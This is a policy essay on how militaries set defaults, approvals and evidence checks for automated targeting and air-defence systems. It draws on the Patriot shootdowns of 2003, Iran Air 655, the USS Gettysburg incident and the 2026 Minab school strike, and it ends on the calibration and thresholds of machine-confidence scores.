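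The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of who was flying where. It still kept its default authority to fire in self-defence.

The British board estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide, and thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, mentions in passing that they had less than ten seconds. The board's estimate is probably better because it had witness statements from both countries. In a minute, a crew might have called the neighbouring battery, but in ten seconds only tighter classification rules or a different rule of engagement could have helped.

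According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command's own investigation found that the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent, and officials attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder. The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but it listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot and how the Army used it. The rules need changing because the crew could follow them and still shoot down a friendly aircraft.

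### The US Navy F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders tried to add a second check by telling batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

Hawley's *Patriot Wars* describes how this safeguard failed. Radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, and its seeker locked on to a nearby Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Nathan White.

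The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. He expected to make another decision before anything fired, but the software did not require one. Commanders had changed what the launchers would do but had left the mode unchanged, so the safeguard depended on everyone remembering how the two interacted.

The official findings describe the error differently from Hawley's account. Central Command concluded that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre had mistaken the jet for a missile, according to a December 2004 *Washington Post* article in the AI Incident Database. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, also wrote of an aircraft classified as a ballistic missile, but cautioned that the data often could not establish exact causes. It is unclear whether the system mislabelled the jet or reported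 a missile that did not exist. Requiring a second radar to confirm the track might have helped in either case.

### What changed after 2003

Two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the war hit friendly aircraft. The other nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the Defense Science Board counted eight of those as successes and one as a probable success. The Board judged that largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack but did not suit a war in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. It recommended giving operators more control and fixing Mode 4 IFF, which had already performed badly in many exercises.

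Training had made the automatic setting more dangerous. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air. The Army's inquiry, quoted in Hawley's 2007 report, criticised "rote drills", found a culture of "trusting the system without question", and concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training.

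The fastest change came after the second shootdown, when the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, withdrew their authority to fire even in self-defence. From then on, each launch needed the Air Force's specific permission. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile may arrive before permission is given. No more missiles came, so nobody found out how much the restriction would have weakened missile defence. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

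The British recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn of every type of IFF failure. The US Army revised Patriot's software, added oversight to the chain of approval, put incidents like those of 2003 into training and taught operators to question the system's classifications. In 2006 it tried out a larger command post, similar in concept to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser, to replace the van from which two people had run engagements.

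These changes helped less than the Army might have hoped. During the 2006 trial, Hawley's team still saw frequent friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them. In 2017 he reported that they continued to occur in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. Hawley has some stake in being right, because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992. But the Defense Science Board also concluded that operators needed more control and training that included unexpected events.

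### Iran Air Flight 655

The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made nearly the opposite mistake by not using the correct data their system had. On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian vessels in the Gulf, the ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had reason to fear an attack, since an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the USS Stark, a year earlier, and intelligence had warned of an Iranian assault that weekend.

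The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that the Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, contradicted what Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first told the public. Crowe described a plane diving at more than 500 miles an hour, between 7,000 and 9,000 feet and outside the usual air corridor. Fogarty found that it was climbing at 10,000 feet, inside the corridor, at 400 to 475 miles an hour.

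The crew misinterpreted Aegis's data on the plane's altitude, speed and bearing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. They concluded that it was descending towards them at the speed of a fighter, and Captain Will Rogers ordered two missiles fired. Rogers later argued that a mix-up over track numbers and the presence of another aircraft contributed to the error.

Later accounts often go further than the findings the newspaper reported from Fogarty's investigation, which concern flight data. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that Aegis identified the plane as a civilian aircraft and that the crew did not seem to recognise this. The difference affects the remedy. If the crew misread correct numbers, they needed a clearer display, but if they overrode a correct label, they needed a rule about who may do so and on what evidence.

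Officials at the time seem to have focused mainly on misreading under stress. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators. Nobody faced discipline, and the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) includes a memorandum directing Central Command to withdraw even an administrative censure.

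Requiring human approval would not have saved the airliner, because a captain did approve the attack. Checking the crew's statements against the system's measurements might have prevented it. When someone reports that an aircraft is descending but the radar has recorded a climb, software can show both and prompt the crew to take a fresh reading before launch, without having to identify the aircraft.

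### USS Gettysburg

Thirty-six years later, on 22 December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, fired missiles at two F/A-18s from its own carrier group. The jets were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The other passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet and fell into the sea.

The Navy released a heavily redacted investigation a year later. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had identified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile, like those the Houthi movement in Yemen had been firing at the carrier group. The ship's IFF equipment had failed repeatedly during the cruise, and the sailors on watch did not know it was not working. Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share their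 positions, had also been unreliable. At the time, the crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage so a helicopter could land.

Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that observers on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, and that the crew tagged the two jets as "unknown". When a ship's IFF is broken, a friendly jet and a missile both appear on the screen as objects that do not reply. Sailors who thought the equipment was working had good reason to treat the lack of a reply as a warning. The display should therefore have shown the status of the IFF equipment beside every identification that relied on it.

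Investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to him. They also faulted people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs, keeping quiet about concerns and relying too much on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). The Navy's tradition of human decision-making did not prevent the decision to fire, because the people involved had a faulty picture of the situation.

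The crew also had little practice with the rest of the group. The Gettysburg was in charge of the group's air defence, but it had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites this shortage of joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that subordinates did not challenge the captain firmly enough.

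Stopping the attack was also hard. A military lawyer with the carrier group noticed friendly markings on what others had taken for a missile, and then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that for almost five minutes the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire. The ship had fired both missiles within about a minute, so a correction that travelled up the chain of command and back would have come too late for the second jet. One person can hold the authority to approve an attack, but anyone who learns that the target is friendly needs a way to stop the firing directly.

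The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. It found that the IFF software problem also affected other ships. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the captain left after a standard two-year tour and that the public version of the investigation does not say whether the Navy removed him for cause.

### Setting the authority before the target appears

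In each of these accidents, the crew's default came from a manual, a software mode or a rule of engagement that someone had chosen in calmer conditions. A targeting staff can choose its defaults openly, for each type of target, before it starts work. The table gives one reasonable set of choices.

| Case | Default if nobody decides | Who approves | What stops the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed site, such as a suspected arms warehouse | No attack. The tool only recommends, and an approval expires after a set time unless staff recheck the evidence | The commander whose authority covers the expected civilian harm, after validation and legal advice | A new sign of civilian use, an entry on the no-strike list, a failed position check or an unresolved objection. Software may impose a hold, but only the approver may lift it |
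| Moving vehicle, such as a suspected missile launcher | No attack. An approval covers one unbroken track and ends if the sensors lose the vehicle | A commander with delegated authority over dynamic targets, followed by a last confirmation from the crew that fires | A broken track, civilians entering the area, a friendly unit that staff cannot rule out, or a call to stop from anyone who can see the target |
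| Incoming missile | The interceptor fires, but only in a mode that a commander has switched on for a stated threat, area and period | The commander in advance, with an operator supervising | A friendly IFF reply, flight unlike that of the expected missile, a position in a return corridor for friendly aircraft, or a radio call from a friendly crew |

An expiry date on an approval keeps people from acting on it too late. Without one, the approval stands indefinitely, and the warehouse may have new tenants by the time an aircraft is free. For the vehicle, continuous tracking is more useful than a time limit.

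The incoming missile is the hardest case, because waiting can also kill people. Software that fires unless a person stops it is reasonable against ballistic missiles, which fly in a way that no aircraft does, but much less reasonable against slower threats that resemble aircraft. When IFF or the data links fail, a battery should keep automatic fire only for ballistic tracks, preferably those that a second radar has confirmed, and require human approval for everything else. This restriction would lead to deaths if a real cruise missile arrived while the equipment was down. But the Tornado's crew died because a poorly connected battery kept its full authority to fire, and someone has to choose between those risks in advance.

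Only an order worded as an order to fire should be able to cause a launch, and the person who gives orders should see the current mode on the same screen as the target. The tactical director in 2003 had neither of these protections.

### What current rules require

No general rule requires armed forces to adopt a table like this one. In the United States, the main policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define the appropriate level or require a person to approve every attack. Most new autonomous weapons must pass a review by senior officials, but systems that defend ships or bases under human supervision, such as Patriot and Aegis, are largely exempt.

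The directive governs weapons, so it has limited reach over software that recommends a target for a person to attack with an ordinary bomb. A provision in the House Armed Services Committee's version of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would close much of that gap. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, it would require the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force, including target development and the choice of weapons. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine this would be a "big change". The provision will become law only if both chambers keep it in the final bill and the President signs it. Even then, the Pentagon would decide what the guidelines say about approval.

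Britain has a broader policy, JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence issued in 2024. It applies to AI across the ministry, including decision support as well as weapons. It requires the ministry's main organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI and to assess the ethical risks of their projects. Because it is internal policy, outsiders have no right to enforce it and the ministry can rewrite it.

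Dozens of states have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. It also covers decision support, and it asks states to train users against automation bias and to keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding, and the European Union's AI Act, which is, exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The main legal constraint therefore remains the attacker's duty under the law of war to verify a target, which does not set a default for software.

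### Whether the law should set a minimum

Supporters of a legal minimum can point to how the Army changed Patriot's default mode. The Army first advised against using automatic mode, had a success with it in one war, and made it standard before the next, even though tests had shown that the system misclassified aircraft. A military service can make such a change without outside approval, but a statute would at least force it to argue its case to a legislature.

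Another reason, according to Clark, is that ordinary planning involves many people with different expertise who check one another's work, whereas an AI tool may take over much of the planning and leave little trace of how it reached its answer. Bill Bender, a retired lieutenant general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the use of AI in target planning "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum".

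Bender also expressed the usual military worry that unnecessary constraints on AI could lead to missed opportunities, and he expects legislators to have trouble loosening them in time as the tools improve. The experience of 2003 supports him to some extent, because the Air Force's restriction on Patriot meant that units might have had to wait for permission while a missile was in the air. The objection is strong enough to justify an exemption for air defence, but it is weak for a warehouse in a planning cycle that takes days, where one more approval does little harm.

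A more serious problem is that a requirement for human involvement may achieve nothing. Hawley writes that American air-defence systems operated for roughly 20 years under a legal mandate for "positive human control", but that nobody clearly defined the term and the mandate had little effect on how the Army developed or used the systems. Officials considered the mandate satisfied if there was "a warm body" at the controls.

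A useful minimum requirement would therefore be more specific than "a human decides". For attacks on fixed sites and vehicles, the law could bar the software from doing anything without approval from a named person who has access to the underlying evidence and the authority to refuse. It could also require that the approval expire. An inspector can test most of this by leaving a recommendation unanswered and watching what the system does.

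## Checking the information beneath a recommendation

A named officer with the evidence on the screen and the authority to refuse can still approve an attack on a school if the evidence wrongly describes it as a naval building. Comparing the recommendation with the target folder won't reveal the error, because the recommendation came from that folder. *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the strike on the school in Minab, Iran, points out that military lawyers who work from the same folder are no better placed to catch the error.

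A false record in a database becomes dangerous when somebody uses it, and targeting software can use it in several places at once. A single entry listing a building as part of a naval base may put a symbol on the map, raise the building's rank, supply a sentence for a language model's summary and fix the aiming point for a missile. A reviewer who looks at all four will see them agree, although they all rest on one claim that may be ten years old. Automation also removes some chances to find the error by accident. An analyst who spent two days putting a target folder together by hand might have come across a recent photograph that contradicted the record.

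Speed also affects how many false records lead to attacks before anyone notices. Suppose one record in 200 describes a building that has since become civilian, and nobody catches the error before the strike. A staff that turns 20 records a day into strikes will hit such a building about once in ten days, and may learn of the first mistake before making the second. At 1,000 records a day, it will hit about five on the first day.

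### How a school stayed on the target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The building had once been military, and a representative of Iranian teachers' unions said it had been the headquarters of the adjoining naval compound, according to *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school*. The compound belongs to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader.

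A satellite image from October 2013 shows the building inside the compound's walls, with raised guard posts and a controlled entrance. By October 2016, new walls separated it from the base, two guard posts were gone, and three gated entrances had been added. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) dates the wall to 2015 and the entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. Images from 2017 and 2018 show grounds painted like those of other schools in the area, and a December 2025 image shows people in front of the building. Amnesty International could not determine when it became a school.

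An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool wasn't linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders, according to *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) complained in a July letter to the defence secretary that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

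The Decoder also cites a *New York Times* report that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the walls, gates and painted playground were already there. The staff may therefore have trusted a military label on imagery that showed a school. Other accounts say the intelligence was ten years old, which may refer to the label rather than the imagery.

The databases carried warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date, but senior commanders bypassed them, according to Cohen in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war. Yuan (2026), summarizing CNN's reporting in Chinese for the Xinhua news agency, adds that Pentagon leaders were pressing junior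 officers for targets. Analysts were short of time, so they first updated the records of missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile threats, and many lower-priority records, including the school's, were not updated. It was reasonable to check the launchers first, but the unchecked buildings should then have come off the strike list.

Strikes across Iran began at 9.45 that morning, and school staff started calling parents at about 10. A satellite image from 10.23 shows the school intact. The provincial governor said the attack came at 10.45, but a father told the Washington Post that he was waiting outside the door after 11.20 when the first missile hit. Just Security reports three strikes, the second of which hit the prayer room where the principal had moved the pupils. It is not known whether anyone reassessed the target between missiles or planners had programmed all three in advance.

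### What is known about the strike

All the detailed counts of the dead come from Iran. According to Cohen, Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. Amnesty International, citing the Iranian authorities, gives 168 as the total for adults and children together, but it could not confirm the number. Somebody may have mistaken a total for a count of children. On 3 March, the Iranian judiciary's news agency announced the deaths of 66 boys, 54 girls, 26 teachers and four parents, which adds up to 150.

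Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, cite Iranian officials as saying that more than 175 children and teachers were killed. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, report at least 157 deaths, and O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports 156. The last two both count 120 children among the dead, which matches the judiciary's breakdown.

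The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a fuller report in April, according to members of Congress, but the Pentagon had not released any findings by 26 November. A US official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved "multiple layers of potential missteps". President Trump said in June that he did not think American forces were responsible.

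Most of what the public knows therefore comes from satellite images and unnamed officials, and some of it is much firmer than the rest.

| Question | Best present answer | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Was the building a school? | Yes, and it had stood outside the base's walls for about ten years | Strong: satellite images, and videos from the classrooms |
| Who attacked it? | Almost certainly the United States | Strong: the preliminary inquiry, and a video of an American-made Tomahawk missile hitting the base next door |
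| Why was it attacked? | Central Command set the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) data | Fairly strong: several news organisations report this from people briefed on the inquiry |
| What did the staff think it was? | Part of the base, or perhaps a factory. They may also have confused it with an arms depot nearby | Weak: the Washington Post's sources differ |
| Did an intelligence agency vet it? | Unknown | Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but nobody has said publicly whether it asked for vetting |
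| Did an AI tool select or rank it? | Unknown | Officials have called an AI error unlikely, but have published no evidence |

If the missiles were meant for the arms depot, they hit the wrong location, and a newer description of the school might not have helped. The pattern of damage makes it less likely that the depot was the intended target. Defense One, citing the *New York Times*, reported that precision strikes hit at least six Revolutionary Guards buildings as well as the school, which suggests that planners gave each building its own aiming point.

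Even the school's location is disputed. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that it was on an active cruise missile base, but Amnesty International's satellite images show it outside the base's walls.

### Whether AI was to blame

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that former military officials blame the people who compile target lists and study satellite photographs. On this account, the compound was probably on a list that the United States had built over decades. The military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites it has already listed. An internet search would have turned up the school, which appeared even in Iranian business listings. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) compares the Minab strike with two American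 strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians.

The limited evidence about the software's role mostly supports this view. The Washington Post reports that Maven suggested, located and ranked targets for the campaign, but does not establish that it did so for this building. A former senior defence official told the newspaper he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list. O'Connor repeats reports that over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike, but does not say what the software did.

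Woodcock and Dorsey think the question of whether AI misidentified the school is too narrow. They accept that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence, but object that it turned the intelligence into operational decisions very quickly and left people fewer chances to verify it. Just Security raises the related possibility that Maven or a similar tool "laundered" the old error by giving it an air of analytical confidence. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up such errors if it simply copies the way staffs already work.

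This is convincing as a general warning, but harder to prove in the case of Minab. A similar error led to the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade long before Maven existed, and according to CNN's sources, the pressure for targets in 2026 came from senior leaders. But those leaders could demand so many targets only because the staff had software to prepare them. In a slower campaign, a low-priority building might have waited weeks, and somebody might have looked at it again. That is plausible, but it remains a guess until investigators publish how the staff handled this record.

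Software could also have helped to prevent the strike. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) states that platforms of this kind can flag old data and prompt staff to bring in newer images. Albergotti describes a review 24 to 48 hours before a strike, in which people can have a computer compare old and new pictures of a suspicious site. But a reviewer who trusts the old label has no reason to suspect the site, so the comparison has to run automatically on every fixed target.

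### A source and a date for every fact

Each statement in a target folder should carry its source, the date someone last observed the fact, and the name of whoever last confirmed it. "Naval building" would become "naval building, from a satellite image of October 2013, not confirmed since". A summary written by a language model should keep these dates, because a reviewer in a hurry may read only the summary.

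At Minab, dates on the screen would have shown that an old description was being presented as current. They might also have revealed a mismatch if the picture was newer than the label. Adding dates is mostly clerical work, and it is hardest for old entries whose sources nobody can now trace. Staff should treat those entries as undated and keep them off strike lists until someone checks them.

Recording the date of information does little good unless the information expires after a set period. According to Woodcock and Dorsey, a former DIA analyst said in a documentary that internal rules required the agency to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. He alleged that the agency often missed these deadlines and that analysts had fully developed only a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran.

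Meeting a review deadline might still not have saved the school, because analysts apparently reviewed the building and kept the old label. The deadline should therefore run from the date of the evidence, not the last review. Otherwise an analyst can make a ten-year-old claim look new by rechecking it against the same ten-year-old file.

The right period depends on how easily the object can change and how many people could die if it has changed. No research cited in this debate gives exact periods, so the periods below are starting points that a staff should adjust as it learns how often old records are wrong.

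| Object | What may have changed | Maximum age of the evidence at the time of the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Runway or bunker far from housing | Whether the enemy still uses it | One year |
| Building well inside a guarded base | Its function, or who works there | 30 days |
| Building in a town or at the edge of a base | Its function, and whether civilians have moved in | Three days |
| Vehicle | Its position, and whether it is still the same vehicle | Minutes, with unbroken tracking |

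These limits apply to the evidence, whereas an approval's expiry date limits how long a commander's decision remains valid. A target needs both, because a commander can approve a strike today based on a photograph from 2013.

The school would fall in the third row. It stood about 74 metres from the nearest building that American forces targeted on the base. A three-day limit would have removed the school from the opening strikes unless someone had looked at a new picture.

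This takes a lot of staff time, but less than it might seem, because staff need to refresh only the records they intend to use. If each building takes two hours, 1,000 buildings take 2,000 hours, or two 40-hour weeks for 25 analysts. A country that chooses when a war begins can usually find that time, but one under surprise attack may not, and would then have to strike fewer fixed sites in the first days.

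The law also affects how much checking a commander can reasonably skip. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. Just Security reaches much the same conclusion, because the site was fixed, American forces could observe it, and unclassified images showed its civilian use.

### New pictures and public maps

Analysts should see the new image next to the one that supported the original description. A reviewer who sees only the latest picture of Minab might still take the building for part of the base, because the two are side by side. The new walls, the three entrances and the missing guard posts are much harder to overlook next to the 2013 picture. This comparison would have shown that the building's use had changed and that reviews had kept the old label.

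Checking images for changes would also have produced false alarms. Amnesty International's images show that the Revolutionary Guards changed walls, gates and guard positions in the military part of the compound too. Software can detect a new wall, but a person has to work out why someone built it. Staff will sometimes have to delay a strike until a satellite passes or clouds clear. Some changes aren't visible from above, so staff would need other evidence to identify a clinic in the basement of an old barracks.

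Software can check a target against a current no-strike list in seconds, but this would have caught the error at Minab only if somebody had put the school on the list. A check against public sources might have done better. According to the Washington Post, an outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. Stewart and Ali found that archived copies of the school's own website show it next to the Revolutionary Guards compound. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare targets automatically with services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person.

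Public maps contain mistakes, and an enemy could add imaginary schools to them. A mismatch should therefore lead analysts to look more closely at the site, not automatically rule it out as a target. Searching for individual buildings could reveal which ones a military plans to attack, so the military should download maps of whole regions in advance and run the comparison on its own computers. The main burden is the analysts' time. If 5 percent of 1,000 targets produced a mismatch and each mismatch took an hour to resolve, analysts would spend 50 hours on them.

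### Vetting and objections that stop the process

Because vetting is optional, it depends on somebody first suspecting the record, and the Minab record did not look doubtful to the people who used it. According to The Decoder, a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting before the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable for a commander. If so, making vetting compulsory should be easy, at least for every building in or beside a populated area.

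Compulsory vetting would have put the school's record in front of analysts whose job was to doubt it. But the DIA had supplied the outdated label, and if Central Command had only asked it whether the record was correct, it might have looked in the same database and said yes. The vetting agency should have to cite evidence newer than the original claim, or state that it has none. An unfavourable answer should bind the commander unless a higher authority overrules it in writing.

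Vetting mainly requires staff. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. A military that makes vetting compulsory without hiring analysts will end up with a backlog or with analysts who approve folders they have not read.

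The analyst's 2019 note needed a way to reach the officer who approved the strike. According to The Washington Post, each entry in the American target database has an identification number, and one agency is responsible for keeping the database up to date. An objection should attach to that number so that it appears wherever anyone opens the record, including in Maven. The software should then block approval until a named person who did not write the original description has resolved the objection with dated evidence. Kaine asked the Pentagon what formal procedures exist for reporting such a concern and for reviewing a target afterwards, which are sensible questions for any military.

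Letting an analyst's objection block a target would have caught the failure at Minab earliest, almost seven years before the attack. It would also let one mistaken or overcautious analyst hold up a justified strike. A deadline for resolving the objection reduces this risk, provided that the target stays off the list if the deadline passes. Staff should have to state what they saw and when, such as "new gate on the north wall, image of 4 May" rather than "looks wrong", so that a colleague can check it.

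If commanders can dismiss all these checks with one click, they will probably do so on the first night of a war. CNN's sources describe warnings that commanders saw and bypassed, so another warning would have added little. Commanders need some way to waive a check, because an old record may describe a missile battery that is about to fire. But each waiver should cover only one target, name the person who granted it and give a reason. It should come from someone who is not responsible for producing targets.

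### MIDB, MARS and checks that share a source

The main American target database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. The DIA plans to replace it with the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), which automates more of the work. The Decoder reports that the change is years behind schedule and that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. It also reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official target database. In the mid-2010s, some American target data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

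A database that automatically imported reports from other tools could have added the 2019 note to the school's record. That is a good reason to finish MARS, but automatic imports would not have solved the whole problem, because commanders bypassed warnings in both MARS and the older MIDB. Yuan reports that both systems already stated that users had to update information on Iranian targets before using it.

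Moving records into a new database can also make them look newer than they are. If MARS showed the date an entry arrived rather than the date of the observation behind it, a description from 2013 could appear to be from 2026. Engineers should transfer the original dates and leave the field visibly empty when a record has none.

A less obvious drawback of connecting more databases is that one source can look like several. If the DIA's label is copied into Central Command's list, a Maven map and an allied database, software that compares the four will find perfect agreement. Like the random agreement of Holbrook's robot, this match would probably make a reviewer more confident without adding any evidence.

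If 10 of 1,000 records are wrong, an independent check that catches 80 percent of the errors leaves two. A check against copies of the same records leaves all ten, even though all 1,000 records match. Software should therefore trace each entry back to the original observation and show the reviewer how many separate observations support it. For the Minab building, the screen might have shown "four databases, one source, 2013".

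## Setting thresholds for machine confidence

An analyst can check where a doubtful entry in a target database came from, but a vehicle that a computer-vision model marked a minute ago has no such history. Often the only guide to how far to trust the label is the model's confidence score, such as 0.92 for "missile launcher", and somebody has to decide how high that score must be before the staff act on it.

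### What a confidence score means

A computer-vision model learns from images that people have labelled. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights until the correct labels tend to get high scores. The model then uses those weights on a new image to give each label it has learned a score, usually between 0 and 1. The software draws a box around anything that scores above a threshold.

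A confidence score of 0.92 for the label "launcher" measures how well the image fits what the model learned about launchers. It can be read as a 92 percent probability that the object is a launcher only if someone has checked that labels with this score are right 92 percent of the time. A model whose training images included no crane lorries may give a crane lorry a high score as a launcher because that is the closest label it has.

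Even a reliable confidence score indicates only how likely a label is to be correct. Shabibi recounts that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that American staff had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, who says they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. Either way, the software had correctly detected a vehicle, but a score for that label could not have shown who was inside.

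Calibration is how closely a tool's confidence scores match the share of its labels that are correct. To measure it, testers run the tool on images whose true contents they know, sort the labels into bands by score, and compare the average score in each band with the share of labels that were correct. If 200 labels scored about 0.9 and 150 of them were correct, the tool was right 75 percent of the time in that band and overconfident by about 15 percentage points. If another 100 labels scored about 0.6 and 60 were correct, the tool was well calibrated in that band.

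Engineers often average the gaps into one figure, the expected calibration error, weighting each gap by the number of labels in its band. In this example it is (200/300 × 15) + (100/300 × 0), or 10 points. That understates the 15-point gap at 0.9, where the staff would be acting, so they should ask for the gap near their own threshold.

A well-calibrated tool can still be useless. If 5 percent of the objects in an area are military, a tool that scores every object 0.05 is perfectly calibrated, but it gives a tank and a tractor the same score.

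### Few real targets, many false alarms

The base rate is the share of examined objects that are of the kind sought. Suppose a drone surveys a district with 1,000 objects, 50 of them military. The tool detects 90 percent of the military objects and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. On average it flags 45 objects correctly and 47.5 wrongly, so only 49 percent of its alerts are right.

In another district, 500 of the 1,000 objects are military, perhaps because an armoured column is passing through. The same tool flags 450 of them correctly and 25 civilian objects wrongly, so 95 percent of its alerts are right. The share is higher because this district has ten times as many military objects to find and about half as many civilian ones to mistake for them, not because the tool has improved.

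This tool is 18 times as likely to flag a military object as a civilian one (90 percent against 5 percent), so an alert multiplies the odds that an object is military by 18. In the first district, the odds start at 1 to 19 and rise to 18 to 19, just under even. In the district with the column, they start at 1 to 1 and rise to 18 to 1. A supplier can measure this multiplier, but only people who know the district can estimate the starting odds. The starting odds may also fall during a campaign, as forces destroy military targets and civilian traffic stays.

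A supplier's claim of "95 percent accuracy" can hide all this, because even a tool that never flagged anything would be 95 percent accurate in the first district.

### How sure is sure enough

Suppose a well-calibrated tool puts the probability that an object is a military target at p. If forces attack, the chance of a wrong strike is 1 − p, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × L_wrong, where L_wrong stands for how bad a wrong strike is. If they hold fire, the expected loss is p × L_missed, where L_missed stands for how bad it is to miss a real target. Attacking has the lower expected loss when (1 − p) × L_wrong is less than p × L_missed, which means when p is above this threshold:

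p* = L_wrong / (L_wrong + L_missed)

If a wrong strike counts as 20 times worse than a missed target, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95.2 percent. If the two count equally, it is 50 percent, and at 100 to 1 it is about 99 percent. Even in the district with the armoured column, where 94.7 percent of alerts are right, an alert on its own falls just short of the 20-to-1 threshold.

The same formula gives a low threshold for warnings. If overlooking a school is 20 times worse than pausing for a needless check, the software should raise a warning once the probability of a school passes 1/21, or about 5 percent. It should also show analysts possible targets at fairly low scores, because checking a false lead takes them only a few minutes. One tool therefore needs several thresholds, depending on what people will do with the result.

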